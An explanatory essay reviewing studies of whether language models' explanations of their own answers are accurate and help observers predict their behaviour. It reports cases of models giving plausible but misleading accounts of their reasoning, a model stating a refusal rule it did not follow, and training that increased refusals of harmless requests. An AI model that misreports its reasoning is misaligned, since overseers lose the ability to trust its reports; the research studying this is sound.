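The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorise definitions and pass exams without being able to use what they learned. If so, a correct definition is not reliable evidence of understanding even in people. The post's author doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, but the study did not give people the same tasks. To show that the tasks were not too hard, Mancoridis and colleagues present selected failures that people who understood the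 concept would not make. These examples show that such failures occurred, but not how often.

The post also criticises the doubling, which does make the classification errors look larger. But the post then halves the rates for generation and editing too, which understates them.

The post also criticises the set of Reddit posts, some of which have no obvious right answer. In one, a 19-year-old worries about his secretive girlfriend, and the question is whether he shows naive cynicism, the bias of assuming that other people have selfish motives. The correct label was the one that at least two of three psychologists chose. Models made the most classification errors on the biases but were best at generating examples of them, so disputed labels may account for some of the errors.

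A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a model lacks a concept. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. For example, a child may fail a test because she doesn't understand the wording. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the example of counting the letter r in "strawberry", which is hard for models largely because they process text as tokens instead of letters. Tokens don't directly show syllables or sounds either, which may explain some failures with haikus and rhymes. Tokenisation is a less plausible explanation for the failures in game theory.

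Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, also finds that models state correct principles without reliably applying them, but attributes this to how they carry out computations, not to missing knowledge. The cause makes little difference to someone deciding whether to rely on a model, because a correct definition is a poor guide to performance either way.

### Evidence from newer models

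Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the benchmark on 2026 models, nor do Mancoridis and colleagues appear to have published a reply to these objections. The original results suggest that training a model to reason helps with some tasks but not others. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, misclassified 9% of the game theory examples, compared with about 24% for DeepSeek-V3. However, it did worse at classifying biases (41% wrong compared with 35%) and at editing (52% compared with 36%).

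*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) provides more recent evidence of a similar gap. It tested 15 models on 400 scenarios about human rights in people's lives. A judge scored each response from 1 to 5 on how well it showed understanding of the situation and how well it worked out what the situation permitted. Every model scored lower on the second measure, by 24% on average. The drop was 28% to 37% for the four weakest models, but only 5% for GPT-6.1-sol. Stronger models therefore seem to have a smaller gap, although the two scores may not be equally hard to earn.

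The gap also depends on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character knows or believes with how well they use this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. For example, a model may recognise that a shopper who picks up a sealed carton of sour milk doesn't know it is sour, but still predict that she will put it back.

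On the SimpleToM benchmark, a Llama model recognised mental states 99.4% of the time but applied them correctly only 27.5% of the time. On OpenToM, the gaps were at most 8.5 percentage points, and on DynToM a Qwen model did 7.3 points better on the applied questions. Interventions narrowed the gap, but this does not show that the models already had the necessary knowledge.

### When an explanation signals a right answer

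The potemkin study compares one definition of a concept with many uses of it. Users often want to know something narrower, whether a particular answer is right, given the explanation that came with it. A definition helps little with this, because nearly all the definitions were correct, whether the later answers were right or wrong. An explanation of the particular answer might be more informative.

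*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) tested this on early language models, mainly InstructGPT. In the simplest dataset, the model read a list of facts, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and had to say who hangs out with a student. A good explanation repeated the two relevant facts.

One study graded explanations on whether they were factual and consistent. An explanation is factual if it agrees with the text the model read. InstructGPT gave a nonfactual explanation when it wrote that a manga series had 64 chapters, because the text gave 24 volumes for that series and 64 for another. An explanation is consistent if the answer follows from it. In one inconsistent explanation, the model correctly reported that one man was born in 1835 and another in 1808, but answered that the man born in 1835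 was older.

Each dataset had 250 test questions, and the InstructGPT counts below are calculated from the published percentages. The questions in the second dataset, Adversarial HotpotQA, are about several paragraphs, some of which are deliberately misleading.

| Dataset and property | Right answers when the explanation had the property | Right answers when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, factual | 120 of 129 (93%) | 17 of 121 (14%) |
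| Simple facts, consistent | 134 of 238 (56%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| HotpotQA, factual | 152 of 199 (76%) | 3 of 51 (6%) |
| HotpotQA, consistent | 152 of 228 (67%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |

An explanation's factual accuracy was a much better sign that the answer was right than its consistency with the answer. Most explanations were consistent with the answer even when it was wrong, so a reader who checked only for consistency would have accepted many errors.

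The figures for the simple facts come from runs in which the model answered first and explained afterwards. The explanation still helped show whether the answer was right, so even an unfaithful explanation can be useful for checking an answer.

Ye and Durrett used this to raise the model's accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. They went through its five most likely answers in order and rejected any whose explanation did not match the facts. The check was easy because a program could look for the two sentences in the text, and those sentences usually settled the answer.

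For more complicated text, they estimated factuality from how many words the explanation shared with the text. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, adjusting the model's predictions with this estimate gave 68.5% accuracy, compared with 65.4% when adjusting them with the model's own probabilities alone.

These models are now very old, but the reasoning models that solved grid puzzles in 2025 also got more grids right when they stated the intended rule. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) used supporting questions instead of explanations. The researchers asked models to predict physical events and also tested whether they had perceived the scene correctly and understood the physics involved. On the Physion and Physion++ benchmarks, models predicted worse on items where they passed all the supporting tests, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected.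 They suggest that models often reach the right prediction through shortcuts.

The results may differ because the supporting information determines the answer more closely in some tasks than in others. Two correctly quoted facts are enough to identify who hangs out with a student. But a model can recognise every object in a scene and still be wrong about what will happen next, or guess the outcome correctly without recognising every object.

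## Predicting a model's behaviour from its own explanations

Researchers can test the simulatability of a model's explanation without knowing how the model works internally. They ask the model a slightly different question and check whether the explanation helped a reader predict the model's answer.

The idea is older than language models, but Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) first applied it to free-text explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. They called the property they measured counterfactual simulatability, where a counterfactual is a changed version of the original question. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a BLT (a sandwich containing bacon) is hard to get in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer.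 The explanation was factually correct but misleading about how the model would answer the related question.

Chen and colleagues found that explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 led to correct predictions of the models' answers to yes-or-no questions about 80% of the time, counting only questions to which the explanation implied an answer. Explanations written before answering were not much better than those written afterwards. How plausible people found an explanation did not correlate with how well it predicted the model's answers, so the researchers warn that training models on human approval may not make their explanations more predictive.

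The study did not measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation. An observer who assumes that a model will repeat its first answer is often right, so the explanations may not account for all of the 80%.

### Measuring the gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison. Their observers were other language models, and the test has five steps:

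1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar question from the same dataset.
3. An observer sees the first question, the model's answer to it and the new question, and predicts the model's new answer.
4. The observer makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
5. The model answers the new question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

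Suppose a model is given a description of a man in his forties with normal cholesterol and blood pressure, and predicts that he doesn't have heart disease. It is then given a second patient who is identical except that he is in his sixties. Without an explanation of the first prediction, an observer might guess that the second patient's age will change the answer. But if the model explained that normal test results matter much more than age, the observer should expect the same answer as before. The explanation helped if the model again predicts no heart disease, and misled the observer if it doesn't.

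The researchers measure the average benefit as a share of the largest possible improvement:

*normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

Observers predicted GPT-5.2's behaviour correctly 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% of the time with them. They gained 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.5, so the normalised gain is 34.7%. A normalised gain of 100% would mean that observers predicted perfectly with explanations, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made their predictions less accurate.

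The study covered 18 models and seven datasets. Six were tables of data about people, with questions such as whether a patient has diabetes or an employee will soon leave. The seventh contained dilemmas about which pedestrians a vehicle should hit. The researchers turned each row into a short description. Each new question differed from the original in at most two features. Using 7,000 pairs of questions and five observers, they found that every model's explanations helped observers predict its answers on average.

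### Gains by model size

| Family | Normalised gain, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) | 11.0%, 15.8%, 24.2%, 29.2%, 33.9%, 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion parameters) | 17.5%, 36.5%, 33.7%, 34.9% |
| GPT-5 (nano, mini, 5.2) | 32.8%, 34.3%, 34.7% |
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 26.8%, 33.8%, 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 (Flash, Pro) | 30.8%, 28.4% |

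The gain rises steadily with model size in the Qwen family. In the Gemma family it doubles between the two smallest models and then levels off. The commercial models show no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of capability. They also varied the reasoning effort of two models over four levels. More effort slightly improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations but did not improve GPT-5.2's.

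The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted the model's behaviour wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6% to 9% for the commercial models they list. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle hit four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

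The dilemmas had the lowest average gain of the seven datasets, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model had a gain of −30.4% on the dilemmas, so observers did better without its explanations.

Some of the remaining error arises because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For the largest Qwen model, an observer that always predicted the model's most likely answer would have had a normalised gain of 77.8%. The measured gain was less than half that, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

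### Explanations borrowed from another model

An explanation might help an observer even if it contains no information available only to the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The replacements were slightly worse in all five families. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma models.

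The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own decision-making, meaning information that an outsider lacks. But the borrowed explanations produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from reasons that any capable model would give for the same answer, such as older patients being at greater risk.

Explanations also reduced the observers' tendency to overpredict changes in the model's answer. When the answer stayed the same, one observer, Qwen3-32B, wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% with them. Stronger observers showed less of this bias and gained less from explanations. The normalised gain, calculated from the published accuracies, was about 34% with Qwen3-32B as the observer and 23% with Gemini 3 Flash.

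### Models that edit their own input

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) found a much clearer trend with model size, using a test without an observer. In the test, a model classified a text and then tried to make the smallest edit that would change its own classification. For example, a model that had called a film review positive might replace "wonderful" with "dreadful". The model then classified the edited text, and the edit counted as faithful if the classification changed.

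The researchers tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters, on classifying film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between model size and the share of edits that changed the classification was 0.87. The share rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. That rate can't continue for long, because six doublings would add 72 points and the share can't exceed 100%.

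Larger models also more often edited the words that people had marked as relevant (a correlation of 0.78 with size). Most edits were small at every size, so the larger models were not simply rewriting more of the text.

This trend may have little to do with self-knowledge. A model that can interpret film reviews can turn a positive one into a negative one, and any competent model, including the one that wrote the edit, will then classify it as negative. Larger models are better at both writing the edit and classifying the result, so their edits would succeed more often even without self-knowledge. A fairer test would check whether a model's edits change its own classifications more often than they change those of an equally good model. Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison by swapping explanations.

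When the researchers prompted models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and closer to what people had marked. But the explanations were less faithful, because the edits changed the classification less often.

### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

The evidence is less favourable for behaviour outside such controlled tasks. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) studied odd behaviour that models showed on prompts drawn mostly from real conversations. The researchers collected 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigator model looked through them for unexpected behaviour. The investigator then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause, and counted how often the behaviour occurred after each edit.

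For example, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this error in only 1 of 30 responses. The original names had apparently led it to treat the two numbers as the limits of the range.

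Five observers then read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour, both with and without the model's own explanation of its behaviour. The incorrect suggestions were hard to spot because the investigator had considered all of them promising enough to test. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not improve the observers' predictions.

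The researchers next trained both models to explain themselves, using more than 20,000 of the investigator's reports for each. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest observers, who had little else to rely on, but reduced the accuracy of the strongest, who already predicted well from the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues found that the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

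A further test suggests that the smaller model had learned to give a certain kind of explanation without learning when it applied. The model judged personal disputes after the user had stated an opinion. It later attributed its verdict to that opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, and in 82% of those where the opinion had made little or no difference.

Karvonen and colleagues caution that their measure may understate what the models learned, because an explanation can identify the cause correctly without being enough to predict the effect of a particular edit. Training worked better when the model only had to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change its behaviour. Both models improved substantially on new cases and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had read the same conversations.

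But this improvement did not seem to depend on privileged access either. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B both learned from the same data about one of the two models. Whichever model the data described, the other predicted its behaviour as well as the model itself did. However, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had earlier found, in *Looking Inward*, that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or may need more training data when the behaviour is this varied.

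### Predictions by people

All these observers were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) also tested 28 people. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation.

Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700 and a normalised gain of about 5%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. For a user who has to decide how far to trust a model, this could be worse than no explanation.

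Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. Other explanations distracted people from a correct guess. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and took it to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The results also depended on the type of follow-up question, with a gain of 6 points when the follow-up added background facts to the original question and a loss of 2 points when GPT-3.5 wrote it.

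Language models gained far more from explanations than people did in the same study, about 30 points for a weaker observer and 15 for a stronger one. Some of this difference may arise because the models, unlike people, could decline to guess. Without explanations, the weaker observer was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of question, which is worse than guessing. On the questions people also answered, a language model made the same prediction as a person only about 60% of the time. Results from model observers are therefore weak evidence of how much an explanation helps people.

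### Tables and open-ended prompts

Both of the larger studies tested Qwen3-8B. Its explanations gave a normalised gain of 29.2% on the tabular questions but did not improve predictions of unexpected behaviour in conversations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks account for the difference, although the model also reasoned before answering in the tabular study and not in the conversation study.

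A tabular question has a short list of features that can affect the answer. The description of a patient mentions perhaps nine features, the answer is yes or no, and the new question changes one or two of the features. Knowing which features count, and in which direction, gives an observer most of what they need to predict the new answer. In a conversation, any property of the prompt can be the cause of the model's behaviour. An explanation of the randomNum error, for example, would have to identify two parameter names in a program of about 50 lines.

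The two studies also selected their cases differently. A model that predicts heart disease probably relies on the usual risk factors, so the usual explanation is likely to be right. This would also explain why another model's explanation works almost as well. Karvonen and colleagues looked specifically for unexpected behaviour, where the usual explanation is most likely to fail.

A version of Qwen3-8B that reasoned before answering had to choose two shows from a list of 14. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was at the top of the list, and in its written reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Popularity is a sensible reason that a person might well have given, but it would not have helped an observer predict the effect of reordering the list.

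Ordinary requests probably fall somewhere between these two settings. Nobody knows how often a user's question resembles the table and how often it resembles the list of shows, so neither study establishes how useful explanations are in general.

### Naming a rule learned from examples

Besides explaining single answers, models can sometimes state a general rule that they learned in training, even if no training example contained it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to give distances between known cities and unknown places with names such as "City 50337". One example gave that place's distance to Sydney as 16,900 km. It takes several such distances to identify a city. The researchers added noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a nearby one could not reveal the answer.

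After training the model on about 5,000 examples for each place, the researchers asked it questions unlike any of those examples, such as what City 50337 is or what people commonly eat there. The model could identify the city as Paris without first writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again.

They also trained the model on inputs and outputs of 19 functions with meaningless names. For a function that divides by 3 and rounds down, one example might show that 19 gives 6. The model could then define some of these functions and compute their inverses, although it had never been trained to write definitions. To rule out lucky guesses, they checked how often the model gave the same definition when asked about a different function.

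The ability was unreliable. The model never learned certain functions, and smaller models had particular trouble with complex rules. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 examples in its prompt than after training on thousands, but the researchers had not tried to get the best results from prompting.

These models could generalise from examples and state the rule. But a definition such as "divide by 3 and round down" describes what the model computes, not how. The results are therefore compatible with Claude's account of its own addition, which identified the operation correctly but described the method inaccurately.

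In other studies, researchers ask models to describe their own tendencies. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) reports that models can describe behaviours they learned in training. In *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett et al., 2025), researchers trained models to give particular weights to the attributes of the options in a decision. A model might learn, for example, to choose flats as if size mattered three times as much as distance from work. The researchers then asked the models how much each attribute mattered and compared the answers with the learned weights. The models' reports were accurate, and training on such reports made them more accurate, including for decisions in which the models had not been trained to use particular weights.

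### Rewarding agreement between words and behaviour

That kind of training needs someone who knows the correct description. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) avoid this by rewarding a model when its description matches its own behaviour. They first taught a model to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. The training included both the probability and sequences of flips for 50 coins, but only flips for the other 50. The model learned to produce realistic flips for these other coins but could not describe their bias.

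They then took 40 of those 50 coins and rewarded the model for stating a probability under which its own flips were likely. If a coin gives 7 heads in 10 flips, a stated probability p of heads scores 7 × ln p + 3 × ln(1 − p). The score is −6.1 for p = 0.7 and −6.9 for p = 0.5, so the accurate description scores higher without anyone telling the model the true probability.

The last 10 coins tested generalisation, because the model had never received a reward for describing them. The researchers scored its statements with R², which is 1 for a perfect match with its flips and 0 for statements no better than always giving the average. The score rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had learned the true probabilities of the other 90 coins scored 0.62.

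Pres and colleagues also applied the method to refusals. Llama 3.1 8B stated that it would not produce discriminatory text, but complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. Training can remove such a mismatch by changing either the statement or the behaviour.

| | Before training | After training the explanations | After training the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
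| Refused requests that its stated rule said it would refuse | 36% | 92% | 62% |
| Normalised gain on 400 borderline requests | −9% | 81% | −29% |

Training the behaviour was much better at making the model safe. It reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful output from 15% to 0.5%, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

A model can earn this reward without its explanations becoming more informative. It could refuse every request and give that as its rule, or give only "be safe", which is consistent with almost any behaviour. The researchers had to add rewards and restrictions to prevent this. The training requests also have to include some that the model refuses and some that it accepts. Qwen3-8B rarely refused anything, so a vague rule fitted its behaviour as well as a precise one. Pres and colleagues also expect the method to miss rare behaviour, because it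 rewards explanations only for behaviour that occurs during training.

### What a trend with size shows

In both studies that found a clear trend, it appeared mainly among fairly small models. A model with 0.6 billion parameters may fail to explain itself because it can't write a clear explanation of anything. The trend suggests that a model needs some minimum capability to produce useful explanations, but it doesn't suggest that explanations keep improving beyond that level.

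The quality of a model's explanations is also not a reliable guide to its capability. Gemma 3 4B had the highest normalised gain of the 18 models, at 36.5%, compared with 28.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, which is far more capable. The margins of error do not overlap.

One possible reason is that more capable models use more complicated criteria, which are harder to explain briefly. Explanations could then improve with model size while the decisions get harder to explain, leaving the gain unchanged. Observers without explanations predicted Opus slightly better than Gemma (74.0% versus 70.4%), which doesn't support this idea, though they may have been relying on common sense instead of anything specific to either model. Researchers could test the idea by comparing models of different sizes whose decisions are equally complicated, measured, for example, by the size of the decision tree needed to reproduce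 each model's answers.

Before training, explanations from Qwen3.5-397B were as unhelpful for predicting unexpected behaviour as those from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. This comparison covers only two models, and the size comparisons on simpler tasks used models from 2025 or earlier, so these results don't show whether the most capable models of late 2026 explain themselves better.

Training can improve a model's explanations without making it more capable. When Pres and colleagues trained Llama to explain itself better, the normalised gain rose by 90 percentage points, while the model's score on the MMLU exam stayed within about two points of its original 62%.
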